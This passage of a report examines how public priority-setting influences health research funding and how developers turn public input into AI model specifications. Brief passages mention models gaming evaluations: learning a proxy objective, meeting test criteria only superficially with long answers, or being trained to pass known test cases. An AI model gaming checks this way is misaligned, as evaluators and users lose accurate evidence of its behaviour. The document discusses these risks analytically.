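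A developer's model should not mediate an exercise about that developer's product, for the same reasons it is a poor choice for sorting the submissions. Even if the mediator is an independent person or model, the organisers should keep every draft and criticism, and let anyone who thinks the final statement misrepresents them attach a dissent in their own words.

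## Getting priorities acted on and measuring the effect

By the time a workshop agrees its Top 10, the partnership has often spent its money and its steering group is exhausted. In *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (Staley, Crowe and colleagues, 2020), a charity employee who had led a partnership said the team had underestimated the work needed to make the best use of the results. Without that work the list may change nothing, and even with it, any effect is hard to show.

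A partnership can have four kinds of effect, and the evidence is much better for some than for others:

- It can change the people and organisations that take part. Interviews show that this happens, but not how often.
- It can change which studies get money. Several teams have counted the studies that match a list, but none has shown how many of them the list brought about.
- It can change what research finds out. The evidence consists of a few individual cases.
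- It can improve patients' health. There is almost no direct evidence of this.

### Effects on the people who take part

Staley and colleagues interviewed 20 people who between them were familiar with 25 partnerships. Patients said they had gained knowledge and confidence and wanted to do more research and campaigning, though not all found a way to. Clinicians said they had become more aware of patients' concerns and had changed how they practised. Some partnerships also changed policy without waiting for any research. A tinnitus partnership noticed that there were no clinical guidelines for children with the condition and brought professionals together to draft some.

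The interviews probably make the method look better than it is. The JLA's central team and two of its advisers helped to find the interviewees, only three of whom were patients, and both interviewers had long experience of developing or supporting partnerships. Giving everyone at a workshop a short questionnaire beforehand and again a year later would show how common these benefits are. Even if they are common, that would not be evidence that anyone had acted on the priorities.

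### Where the money for childhood cancer research went

The most detailed recent evidence on funding comes from Bish and colleagues' mapping of childhood cancer research, published in August 2026. They contacted 63 funders and searched the public databases of three more. Thirty funders had relevant grants, which covered 452 studies and totalled nearly £113 million between January 2020 and July 2025. One researcher read the summaries and matched each study's aims to the partnership's 23 priorities. A second independently checked a random fifth of the studies, and the two agreed in 88% of cases.

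| Priority and its place in the joint list | Studies with this as main aim | Studies with this as secondary aim | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Effective and kinder treatments | 289 | 76 | £94.2 million |
| 2. Causes and prevention | 63 | 10 | £16.6 million |
| 3. Psychological, practical and financial support | 7 | 1 | £0.7 million |
| 4. Faster diagnosis | 6 | 9 | £2.6 million |
| 5. Relapse | 36 | 8 | £9.6 million |
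| 6. A better experience in hospital | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| 9. Treatment closer to home | 2 | 1 | £0.2 million |

The sixth priority was the children's first choice. Four priorities outside the Top 10 also received nothing: the move from children's to adult services, the emotional wellbeing of staff, the long-term effects of additional medicines such as painkillers, and the experience of having a Hickman line.

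The £94.2 million is weak evidence that the partnership succeeded, even though funders spent most on the question that participants ranked first. Bish and colleagues don't claim it as a success. The priority covers any treatment that might work better or be easier to bear, including treatments for relapsed cancer, so almost any study of a new cancer drug fits. About 85% of the 365 studies that matched it were pre-clinical, meaning laboratory work that comes before tests in patients. All but one of the 30 funders had funded research that matched this priority.

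The matching also couldn't show whether funders had used the list. The team had a category for studies that fitted no priority, but all 452 studies fitted at least one, which could have happened even if funders had never read the list.

There is also no comparison with what funders would have paid for anyway. The partnership held its final workshop in November 2022, about halfway through the period the mapping covers, so grants from the first half can't have been a response to the Top 10. Many of the later grants probably continued work already under way.

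A study could count under several priorities, so the amounts for all 23 add up to about £140 million, although the funders spent only £113 million.

The zeros are more informative because the matching was so generous that even a loosely related study of children's experience in hospital should have appeared. The team may have missed some small charities, 17 funders declined or did not reply, and the mapping left out core funding for research centres. Hospitals also don't need a study to buy better food. Even so, there is clearly a major gap, and it concerns what the children wanted most.

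A meeting of 16 funders after the partnership suggested a possible cause. The funders thought they were largely funding what they should. Bish and colleagues wondered whether each organisation assumed that others were paying for the rest. A shared public table of grants by priority would at least make that assumption hard to maintain.

### Palliative care, diabetes and ME/CFS

Palliative care has the longest record of tracking research against published priorities. Marie Curie (2017), a charity that funds research in the field, matched research from 2014 to all 83 questions from the first palliative care partnership, which provides a baseline from just before the partnership published its list in 2015. Crooks and Best (2023), in *Addressing the Palliative and End of Life Care Research Priorities of Patients*, then mapped grants that started between January 2015 and October 2022, but only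 against the 11 highest priorities. All 11 had received some money. Bish and colleagues report that the first priority, care outside working hours, ranked ninth of the 11 for direct funding.

Hudson and colleagues put total funding for out-of-hours care at £1.6 million across 11 grants. Marie Curie, which used the Top 10 in its own open calls between 2015 and 2019, gave more than £1 million to seven projects on the subject, according to a blog post for BMJ. If those seven are among the 11, one charity that had adopted the list supplied most of the money for the list's first priority, and other funders may have taken much less notice of it.

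*Does funded research reflect the priorities of people living with type 1 diabetes?* (Boddy, Cowan and colleagues, 2017) compared 859 questions from patients and carers with 172 British research projects. Most of the questions came from the diabetes partnership's survey, and the team used them in their original wording, including those the partnership later rejected. Patients and researchers shared an interest in controlling blood sugar, preventing complications and finding causes and cures. But no project dealt with alternatives to injections, the psychological effects of living with diabetes, or how menstruation and the menopause affect it.

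Boddy and colleagues also found that a shared topic can hide a disagreement. Patients' questions and the funded projects both concerned how services deliver care. Patients asked why they couldn't get enough blood test strips, or why some centres offered no education programme, while the projects studied why patients didn't take their medication or turn up for eye screening. A mapping that only counted studies under "care delivery" would have treated these as a match.

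The fourth mapping concerns ME/CFS, a long-term illness that causes exhaustion and often gets worse after even slight exertion. In *Recent research in myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome*, Todhunter-Brown, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found 639 studies published worldwide between January 2018 and May 2023. About 53% looked at causes, 26% at what could be done about the illness, and 15% at diagnosis and assessment. They found some evidence on every priority from the ME/CFS partnership, though often not much. Only 11% of the studies were limited to people who get worse after exertion, a symptom doctors now require for a diagnosis. So some studies that appear to match a priority may have included people with a different illness.

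| Subject | When people set the priorities | Research that the team counted | Where research fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood cancer | 2020 to 2022 | Grants from 2020 to 2025 | Hospital experience and four other priorities |
| Palliative care | List published in 2015 | Grants that started from 2015 to 2022 | Out-of-hours care, first on the list but ninth for direct funding |
| Type 1 diabetes | 2010 and 2011 | Projects from 2010 and 2011 | Injections, psychological effects, menstruation and menopause |
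| ME/CFS | 2022 | Studies published from 2018 to 2023 | Diagnosis and treatment, compared with causes |

Only the palliative care mapping mainly covers research that started after its priority list appeared. The diabetes study compares two sets of priorities from the same period, and most of the studies in the ME/CFS map came out before the partnership had finished. These two are useful as baselines and for government planning. The Usher Institute's *Myalgic Encephalomyelitis / Chronic Fatigue Syndrome (ME/CFS)* reports that the British health department commissioned the ME/CFS map, whose findings contributed to a government plan in July 2025.

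In the childhood cancer, diabetes and palliative care mappings, the gaps tend to concern daily life, support and the running of services. Crowe and colleagues described much the same mismatch. Part of it could be unreal, because grant summaries can have too little detail to classify. *Learnings from a portfolio analysis*, on the UK's two largest palliative care research funders, found that applicants' summaries often lacked the information needed for classification. But missing details are more likely to hide a study's secondary aim than its main topic, such as hospital visiting hours.

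### Do researchers change their plans?

Grant counts don't show why researchers applied, so it helps to ask them. Staley and colleagues heard of no researcher who had changed plans to take up a priority or dropped a subject because it was missing from a list. Researchers tended to use a priority to strengthen the case for a study they already planned. One said the Top 10 had been great for the parts of an application that explain why the research is needed.

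Only three of the interviewees were researchers who had worked with a list they hadn't helped to make. If one in five such researchers had changed their plans, there would still be about a 51% chance (0.8³) that three picked at random would include none of them. The finding is a little stronger than this suggests, because the interviewers advertised for researchers who had used a list, and the people who had led partnerships had good reason to mention any researcher they knew who had changed plans because of one.

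Some interviewees worried that researchers could "game the system" by squeezing a favourite idea into a broad priority. In *More than a Top 10*, the full report on the interviews, Staley and Crowe (2019) warn that funders may also use priorities to "endorse and legitimise what they have already planned to do". Some charities relied on patient reviewers to catch weak claims, but weren't sure how reviewers checked those claims.

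A priority list can have an effect even when nobody changes their plans. If a funder has two good applications and money for one, it may choose the one that addresses a Top 10 priority. Some researchers also said that having their topic on the list gave them the confidence to keep applying. To detect these effects, a study would have to look at rejected applications as well as successful ones.

Other priorities fail for practical reasons. One funder wrote a call for proposals without talking to anyone from the partnership, and worded it so badly that nobody could design a study to fit. A partnership on young people's mental health had asked how parenting styles affect treatment results, but funders thought the question was about parents who are mentally ill. Patients and carers can prevent such mistakes, yet few partnerships had involved them in turning priorities into research questions.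 When a public funder asked for a survey of how the health service manages continence in disabled children, parents pointed out that it would miss everything families do themselves. The researchers included this point in their application and won the grant, and two of the parents joined the research team.

Whether an organisation keeps promoting the priorities also matters. The lead of a partnership on cellulitis, a skin infection, said it had no charity supporting it and lost momentum, whereas the same person's eczema partnership had the support of a national society. A partnership on Lyme disease, whose treatment is contested, couldn't recruit any clinical researchers to its steering group. Seven years later, no UK research had addressed its priorities.

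### A list whose authors could carry it out

By contrast, members of Paediatric Emergency Research UK and Ireland have now addressed most of the priorities on the network's 2015 list for children's emergency care, according to Sloane and colleagues. The network, which runs studies across many hospitals, drew up the list by surveying its members, all of them health professionals. Sloane and colleagues report that the list formed the basis of the network's work for ten years. They cite a trial that compared two drugs for prolonged seizures and a study that tested guidelines for children with a type of rash that can signal serious infection.

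This list was the worst by the usual standards of public involvement, since no patient or parent had any part in it, but it was apparently the one that people acted on most. The people who chose the questions had the patients, hospitals and skills to answer them, so they needed nobody else to take an interest except the funder.

Part of this success may be illusory in the same way as the £94.2 million, because professionals who list the studies they would like to do, and then do them, may only have written down their existing plans. Sloane and colleagues, two of whom were first authors on the studies just mentioned, do not say how many priorities members addressed, so an outside audit would be useful.

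The network has adopted the new Top 10 that it produced with parents, and intends to follow it for at least five years. The list includes clinical questions, such as how to identify babies and children at risk of sepsis, and others about communicating with families and caring for children with special educational needs. If members answer only the clinical questions, that will show that the ability to carry out a list matters less than whether the list suits the people who do the work.

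### Breathing exercises for asthma, from question to result

One priority can be traced almost all the way to its effect. The JLA's first partnership, on asthma, prioritised the question of whether breathing exercises help. One research leader credited the partnership with making the subject prominent, and a funder later paid for a trial.

A British trial called BREATHE tested this question in 655 patients from general practice whose asthma was not well controlled. One group received a DVD and a booklet that taught the exercises, a second received the booklet and three sessions with a physiotherapist, and a third received only their usual care.

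*Systematic review of effectiveness and quality assessment of patient education materials and decision aids for breathlessness* reports that quality of life improved by 0.28 points more in the DVD group than in the usual care group, with a plausible range of 0.11 to 0.44. The physiotherapy sessions had about the same effect. The questionnaire runs from 1 to 7, and researchers commonly treat 0.5 as the smallest change that matters to a patient, so the average benefit was small. But the DVD was cost-effective, and almost everyone interviewed for *Patients' experiences of breathing retraining for asthma* valued the training.

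The result was useful partly because the health service has too few physiotherapists with the right skills to teach everyone in person. *One year later* describes how the team put a version online, free for patients and professionals. The medical question isn't fully settled. A 2020 review that included BREATHE found possible benefits, with certainty ranging from moderate to very low depending on the outcome. Because more trials followed, *Breathing Exercises as Adjunct Therapy in Adult Asthma* reviewed the evidence again and examined whether people who feel better also have better-controlled asthma or need less medication.

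This case is encouraging, but the evidence is weak in two places. The only evidence linking the partnership to BREATHE is the match in subject and one person's judgement, and a funder might have paid for such a trial anyway. And nobody has shown how many people with asthma are healthier because the programme exists. We also can't infer a success rate from one success. When Hudson and colleagues checked the 83 palliative care questions from 2015 against later reviews of research, they found partial answers to 20 and a full answer to none.

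### Making it more likely that someone acts

The simplest remedy is for a funder to commit itself before the ranking. Charities that fund research can do this most easily when they lead a partnership. One charity told Staley and colleagues that its trustees now expected progress reports on the ten priorities. None of the charities had decided to fund only listed priorities. That seems sensible, because patients and clinicians are unlikely to propose some of the basic science that later treatments depend on.

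Money alone may not be enough to get priorities acted on. Some funding calls on Top 10 subjects attracted few good applications because too few researchers had the skills or the interest. The MS Society, a multiple sclerosis charity, responded by working with research groups to plan a trial, which an American charity then funded.

The JLA's funder, the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), runs a rolling call for studies that address JLA priorities. Fuse's *Funding opportunities* still listed it as open in July 2026. Edinburgh Neuroscience's *NIHR James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships (rolling call)* describes a recent version that highlights four priorities from the new palliative care list, including how to help people die well at home and how to meet the needs of people who live alone. An earlier version covered the first priority, on dementia.

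The call gives researchers a reason to read the lists, but it also changes their emphasis. Most of the studies it suggests would evaluate an intervention, such as training for staff, which suits questions about what works more than questions about what dying at home is like. A call can also come late. NIHR's *Research for Patient Benefit March 2025* (2025) highlighted the digital mental health priorities about seven years after that partnership had finished.

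NIHR should publish how many applications the JLA call receives and how many it funds. It has done so for a similar call on gaps identified by NICE, the body that writes national clinical guidelines. That call led to 80 applications and 16 studies worth £29 million.

Funders can also combine lists. Parkinson's UK and Marie Curie worked with other charities on incontinence, which appeared in several Top 10s. To make this easier, Crocker, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*, sorted 515 priorities from 51 partnerships into 89 shared themes and subthemes, and built a free tool for searching them. This helps funders that don't focus on one disease, but grouping makes already broad priorities even broader, so researchers should go back to the original submissions.

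Lists also go out of date, and updating them lets people say what still bothers them. In palliative care, out-of-hours care fell from first place in 2015 to ninth in 2025, while dementia rose from 14th to first. Ranks are too unstable to treat the fall as evidence of progress. In the 2025 exercise, adequate pain relief came first of 79 questions in the interim survey and 22nd of 24 at the workshop a few months later. A group of people with lived experience advised the project and persuaded it to promote all 24 questions, so that funders would not overlook pain. Other partnerships could easily do the same.

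### How to measure a list's influence

To find out whether a list changes funding, someone has to estimate what funders would have done without it. The questions that narrowly miss the Top 10 offer a fair comparison. They have been through the same surveys, evidence check and workshop, but they usually get less publicity. A study could work like this:

1. Before the partnership publishes its list, the researchers write down what would count as addressing each question. Sharing a topic is not enough. The study must be able to answer a stated part of the question.
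2. They collect applications from the main funders, both successful and rejected, for five years before the list and at least five years after it.
3. They remove the dates and any mention of the JLA. A researcher and a patient then separately match the applications to the questions.
4. They compare the change for the Top 10 with the change for the near misses.

The estimate is then:

effect of the list = (Top 10 after − Top 10 before) − (near misses after − near misses before)

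If funded studies on the Top 10 rose from four a year to nine, while those on the near misses rose from three to six, the estimated effect would be two extra studies a year, which is the Top 10's increase of five minus the near misses' increase of three. A partnership that claimed credit for all nine studies, or even for the extra five, would probably be overstating its effect. Making the same comparison for applications would show whether researchers had changed what they proposed or funders had only chosen differently.

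The comparison will understate the effect if partnerships publicise the near misses, and overstate it if researchers abandon near misses to work on the Top 10. Workshops may also favour subjects that were already becoming popular, which should show in the figures from before the list. Ten questions are too few for a firm answer, so evaluators would need to combine data from many partnerships. They should count studies as well as money because, as Staley and Crowe point out, a small set of interviews can answer one question while another needs an expensive trial.

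Some of the data already exist. Marie Curie's baseline for palliative care covers all 83 questions, but the later mapping left out the 72 that could have served as a comparison. Someone could still match the later grants to those 72. Bish and colleagues could divide their grants at November 2022 and compare the Top 10 with the other 13 priorities, though they would need to exclude the first priority, which would outweigh the rest.

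A funder could run a better test. NIHR can't feature every priority in its rolling call, so it could draw lots among the suitable ones to decide which to feature first. Any later difference in applications between the featured priorities and the others would almost certainly be due to the call. This would measure the effect of advertising a priority with money attached, which is the part a funder controls, rather than the effect of the priority list alone.

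Effects on health are much harder to measure, because a priority has to lead to a study, the study has to produce a clear answer, and the answer has to change care. Following a sample of priorities from start to finish, including the failures, would be more informative than collecting success stories like the one about asthma.

### What an AI developer should promise and publish

A developer that receives a public list of priorities both funds and does the research, so it could act on the list as thoroughly as the children's emergency network did. But it could also present its existing plans as a response to the public, and outsiders would find this even harder to detect than in health research, where grants are usually public.

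Staley and Crowe advise partnerships to settle at the start who owns the results, who decides how to use them, who is accountable for the next steps and who pays for them. For an AI exercise, the developer should answer these questions before the first survey opens, in a public statement that includes:

- the name of a senior person who is responsible for the response, and how much staff time that person can use
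- a date by which the developer will reply to every item on the list, including the ones it rejects
- anything it will not change whatever people say, with reasons
- what will count as acting on an item, such as a new line in the specification or a measured change in how the system behaves.

The developer should also give the independent convener a confidential copy of its current plans for the system. The convener would keep the copy sealed until the developer has replied to the list, then report which changes the developer had already planned. This would provide the comparison that the childhood cancer mapping lacked, without showing the plans to competitors.

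For the hospital ward's AI system, the published response might look like this, with invented figures:

| Request | Already planned? | Response | Test cases passed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a nurse when a patient becomes distressed | Yes | Done | 11 of 20, then 17 of 20 |
| Don't break the news of a death afresh every hour | No | Done | 4 of 20, then 16 of 20 |
| Let relatives read what the patient has said | No | Refused, because the patient has a right to confidentiality | None |

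Only the second row is good evidence that the list had an influence. The first change is welcome, but patients would have got it anyway. The refusal is also useful, because relatives can dispute the reason or take the matter to the hospital. OpenAI has changed its Model Spec after gathering public input, and a record like this would show which of those changes it would have made without that input.

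Patients, relatives and nurses should write the test cases, and the convener should keep them from the developer until the changes are finished, so that nobody can train the system to pass them. The convener should also test a few requests that narrowly missed the list. If the system improves just as much on those, the gains probably come from a generally better model rather than from work on the listed priorities.

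This sort of measurement is far quicker than waiting for a clinical trial, but the results go out of date sooner, because a developer may replace its model within months and the new one may handle grief worse. The developer should therefore have the convener repeat the tests on each new version and publish the results in the same table. Two of the three patients whom Staley and colleagues interviewed had trouble finding out what had happened to their priorities, and it wasn't clear whose job it was to tell them. In an AI exercise the convener should keep the table up to date, with money set aside for this from the start.

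Passing a test doesn't show that patients are better off. To find out, the hospital could introduce the changed system on different wards at different times, in random order, and compare how often patients become distressed with and without it.

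## Turning a public ranking into instructions a model is trained on

A developer that has promised to act on a public list still has to turn each item into something it can train a model on. Suppose the top item on a list about health advice is how honest a chatbot should be with someone who has a poor prognosis, and a woman whose cancer has spread asks the chatbot whether her new chemotherapy will cure her. Before the list can affect the reply she gets, the developer has to write a rule with examples, produce training data from it, train the model and test how it behaves, and some of what people wanted can be lost at each step.

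### What each step can lose

"Be honest" is too vague to settle whether the chatbot should volunteer survival figures to her. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes the same point about honesty and recommends spelling out where two rules conflict. The Model Spec does this for honesty and warmth by telling the model to be polite but to avoid white lies that amount to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and work against their interests.

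OpenAI also has a good test of whether a rule is specific enough. Given a realistic request, one reader should be able to write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule. This rule might pass: "Tell the patient truthfully whether the treatment can cure her, ask how much she wants to know, and give survival figures only if she asks for them."

Caputo describes how courts clarify a rule by applying it to varied cases, and a specification's examples can do the same if they are hard enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples in the October 2026 version have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. An example in which the chatbot refuses to tell a dying woman that she is cured would have this fault. A more useful example would show what the chatbot should do if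 she says she doesn't want any numbers and then asks whether to book a holiday for next summer.

The developer then needs far more training conversations than the rule has examples, and often has a model write or judge them. If nearly all of them involve calm people who write fluent English, the model being trained gets little practice with a frightened man who sends short, misspelled messages about his mother. Exceptions to the rule are also easy to lose, since one that applies in one in a hundred real conversations may hardly appear in the training data.

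Even good data can produce the wrong behaviour. OpenAI says training can accidentally teach a model something inconsistent with the Spec and can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, which *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes as learning an internal objective that merely correlates with the specified one. For example, the chatbot might learn to ask "How much would you like to know?" before every medical answer, including when a father asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish baby.

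The last step is to test the model. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies against their developers' own written specifications, focusing on cases where the same model wrote and judged the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on average against Anthropic's constitution. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% against OpenAI's Spec, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation. Both models are now old, and OpenAI reports that its newer models follow the Spec better. The judging is a bigger concern, because a model that misreads a rule when writing an answer will probably misread it the same way when marking one.

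Testing the model against the written rule also can't detect anything lost before the rule was written. Suppose the rule matches what people wanted in 80% of cases and the model follows the rule in 90%. The developer could truthfully publish a score of 90%, although the model might do what people wanted in only about 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9). To measure the whole loss, the participants have to write the test cases themselves.

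### Why an order is not enough

Suppose the public ranks honesty above kindness, and the developer has two possible answers to the woman with cancer. Answer X tells her bluntly that the treatment won't cure her and quotes the survival figures. Answer Y tells her that a cure is very unlikely, explains what the treatment can still do, and leaves out the figures. A panel scores X at 0.9 for honesty and 0.2 for kindness, and Y at 0.8 for honesty and 0.9 for kindness.

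If w is the weight on honesty and 1 − w the weight on kindness, the total scores are:

X: 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w

Y: 0.8w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.1w

| Weight on honesty | Score of X | Score of Y | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.84 | Y |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.82 | Y |
| 0.875 | 0.8125 | 0.8125 | Tie |
| 0.95 | 0.865 | 0.805 | X |

Every row follows the ranking, since honesty always has more weight than kindness. Choosing Y over X gives up 0.1 of honesty to gain 0.7 of kindness, so X wins only if honesty has more than seven times the weight of kindness, which means a weight above 0.875. A developer could choose either answer and still claim to be following the public's ranking.

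An organiser can narrow the range by asking people to choose between answers. Someone who prefers Y to X has a weight below 0.875. A third answer, Z, might score 0.6 for honesty and 0.9 for kindness because it hints at a cure. If the same person prefers X to Z, her weight is above 0.7. Her two choices place her weight between 0.7 and 0.875, a much narrower range than the developer could get from the ranking.

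This arithmetic works only if people would give up some of any one value for enough of another, and they may not. A participant might accept a gentler tone but never a false statement about a cure, and the developer should record that as a limit rather than a weight. Her weights may also change with the subject. She might want complete bluntness about a dangerous dose and more tact about a death.

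Developers already face this problem. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Someone still has to decide what good judgement is when the most honest answer and the most caring answer differ.

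### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023, Anthropic ran an early trial of the whole conversion with the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit. A broadly representative sample of American adults proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals through Polis, and the organisers kept 95 ideas that had support across groups. The project's paper, *Collective Constitutional AI*, describes the exercise as one process, from choosing the population to training and evaluating a model.

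The organisers had to edit what people wrote because Constitutional AI requires principles that a model can use to compare two answers. They turned statements about what AI should do into instructions to choose the answer that did it better. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on principles of its own. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias and did about as well as the other on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.

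This was good evidence that a developer could train on publicly written principles without making the model worse, but weaker evidence that the model did what the public had asked. A bias test covers principles about equal treatment but reveals little about the others, which would each need their own test cases.

Constitutional AI can also lose information about how strongly people supported each principle. Votes decide which principles enter the constitution, but the original method then picks one at random for each comparison. A principle that nearly everyone supported therefore has no more influence than one that narrowly qualified, and a subject with several principles has more influence than a subject with one.

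### OpenAI's public input on the Model Spec

OpenAI started with people's choices between answers rather than with principles. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each reviewed five to 20 requests whose best answer was debatable. For each request, they ranked four answers, three of which a model had written to represent different opinions, and explained their ranking. They also scored some criteria for a good answer and could add their own.

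The participants didn't read the Model Spec. To compare their views with it, the team had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec. The participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. The main disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

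The 80% agreement is hard to interpret because the ranker had already been trained on human preferences. Its rankings might match people's partly because it can predict what they like, regardless of what is in the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably affects how the ranker interprets the Spec. A simple check would be to have the ranker repeat the task without the Spec. If agreement stayed close to 80%, the original figure would be poor evidence that people agreed with the Spec.

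#### From disagreements to new wording

The team tried two ways to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a researcher read people's responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' explanations supported them. In the other, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. The automated method can handle far more people, but it missed things. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the automated method did not.

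OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them. The pressure ulcer partnership learned what the wife of the man with two ulcers really wanted only because someone phoned her. It would have cost OpenAI little to send each proposal back to 50 of the people whose answers had prompted it.

The company then reviewed the proposals internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, describes three results:

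- OpenAI reworded its rule on political content. The old version allowed "general persuasive political content", and the new one makes clear that content for a broad audience is acceptable even if it concerns a particular politician or party.
- It declined to allow more political content tailored to individuals, which many participants had favoured, because of the risk of political targeting on a large scale.
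- It put off allowing erotica for consenting adults. A large share of participants supported this, and OpenAI had already said it intended to move that way, but it wanted more work on safeguards first.

The Spec that OpenAI (2025) published that October matches this account. It includes the new political wording and gives a persuasive speech for an election candidate as an acceptable example. It still bars erotica in most contexts and messages designed to manipulate a particular person or group. In another example, the model criticises "conversion therapy" as unscientific, which fits the disagreement over pseudoscience.

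OpenAI had a good reason to decline the request about tailored political content. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and a letter that persuades one neighbour looks harmless. They were never prompted to consider what would happen if a campaign sent a million such letters. OpenAI's staff weighed that risk themselves. They could instead have explained it to a group of participants and asked them again, since the Quebec trial suggests that people may change their priorities when they hear from others with different knowledge.

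OpenAI adopted a change that clarified an existing policy, but the two larger changes that people supported were delayed or failed. OpenAI says it is less likely to change rules with higher authority. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules with the most authority, which users can't override.

### Criteria written for individual requests

The rankings showed which answers people preferred but not always why. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the participants' criteria into a public dataset. For each request, people had rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and some had written their own. The team used language models to filter out unusable entries, such as "Yes", and contradictory ones, such as a demand to be neutral while taking a side. This left 986 requests and around 15,000 criteria.

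The team published a full version, which keeps conflicting criteria, and a core version with up to four highly rated criteria per request. Under the core criteria, an answer about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy should cite real trials, present the arguments on both sides, discuss the effect on people's willingness to work, and avoid implying that poorer people are lazy. A tester can check an answer against these criteria more easily than against "be balanced".

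The full version's scoring shows how a technical choice can affect people's influence. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. Participants didn't see each other's criteria, so each criterion a participant wrote was rated only by that participant. Someone who rated their own criterion 10 therefore had as much influence as the 16 people together.

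The core version has the opposite problem. Hitzig and colleagues say it often reflects the dominant views among the participants. In one request, a parent wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The core criteria tell the model to avoid personal opinions, but also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent with traditional religious beliefs would probably consider that affirmation an opinion, but the team's process treated the two instructions as compatible.

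In the same example, the test wrongly credited an answer from GPT-5's chat version with affirming that same-sex relationships are equally legitimate. The published answer instead suggests telling the child "In our family, we believe", followed by a blank for the parent to fill in. People should check a sample of such marks by hand before anyone relies on the total.

To test whether the criteria predict people's preferences, the team had 982 people (685 returning participants and 297 new ones) rank new answers to 140 of the requests. People preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order. The core version, which drops most of the criteria, did about as well as the full one. That is reassuring about the average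 participant, but the team could still have dropped the criteria that mattered most to a minority.

Hitzig and colleagues also tested five models from the GPT-5 family, and all scored well above 50%. They warn against using the score as a training target, because a model could learn to write long answers that meet every criterion only superficially. It would be safer to use the criteria only for testing and to train on other material.

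### Collecting reasons and recording disagreement

The moral graph, a method the Meaning Alignment Institute proposed in 2024, collects people's reasons instead of their rankings. A chatbot interviews each participant about a particular situation and summarises what they think deserves attention in it as a value. Other participants then compare pairs of values and judge whether someone who moved from one to the other would have become wiser about such situations. Each judgement adds an arrow between two values, and the values with the most arrows pointing to them become guidance for the model.

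For the woman with cancer, one participant might want the chatbot to protect her hope. Another might want it to find out what she is hoping for and tell her honestly whether the treatment could help with that. If many people thought the second value was a wiser development of the first, the developer would have an instruction and a reason for it. The reason would help in cases nobody had discussed, such as a patient who hopes only to live until her daughter's wedding.

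The chatbot that summarises the interviews can distort what people meant, as can anyone who merges survey submissions. People from different religious or cultural backgrounds may disagree about which value is wiser, and a graph that draws a single arrow for the majority would hide that disagreement.

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, would keep such disagreements in the specification itself. Their proposal is for models that a country develops under a public mandate, with Denmark as the main example. Anyone could propose or challenge a provision, and a committee of citizens and developers would give each provision a status:

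- Settled, if the committee agrees on the text without serious objection. Commitments based on human rights start with this status.
- Contested, if people still disagree after an informed discussion, and the disagreement concerns values and divides social groups rather than individuals. The document then includes a main version and at least one minority version of equal standing.
- Underdetermined, if the document deliberately leaves the matter open, for example because it depends on which country's law applies.

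People could easily disagree about the rule on survival figures. Most might want the chatbot to wait until a patient asks, while a minority might want it to offer the figures because patients need them to plan. The model could use the majority's version by default and let a hospital or charity choose the other. It could also explain both views or refer the question to a person.

Beltoft and colleagues want the same committee to draft both versions, so that the minority's is written as well as the majority's. They also point out that a record of losing positions makes capture easier to detect. If the patients' version were in the minority at every revision, readers would have good reason to suspect that professionals controlled the process.

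#### A test by simulation

The team tested the idea only in a simulation, with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of whom were developers. A run passed if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless. When hostile citizens tried to insert harmful provisions, at least 95% of runs passed as long as no more than 55% of citizens were hostile. When they instead flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, the limit was 80%. Even without hostile citizens, the committee could not keep up. It could consider only 20 items a round, and after 100 rounds an average of 465 were still waiting.

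These results depend heavily on the assumption that all the developers mean well. In the simulation, a well-meaning committee member votes for a harmful provision by mistake 15% of the time, and a hostile member votes for it 95% of the time. If every developer were hostile and every citizen honest, a harmful provision would get an average of 55% of the votes, and it needs only 50% to pass. The simulation is therefore no reassurance to people who worry mainly about the developer. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that a committee could also ignore what citizens propose, and that it is hard to design a process that prevents this.

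### Whether developers have adopted public input

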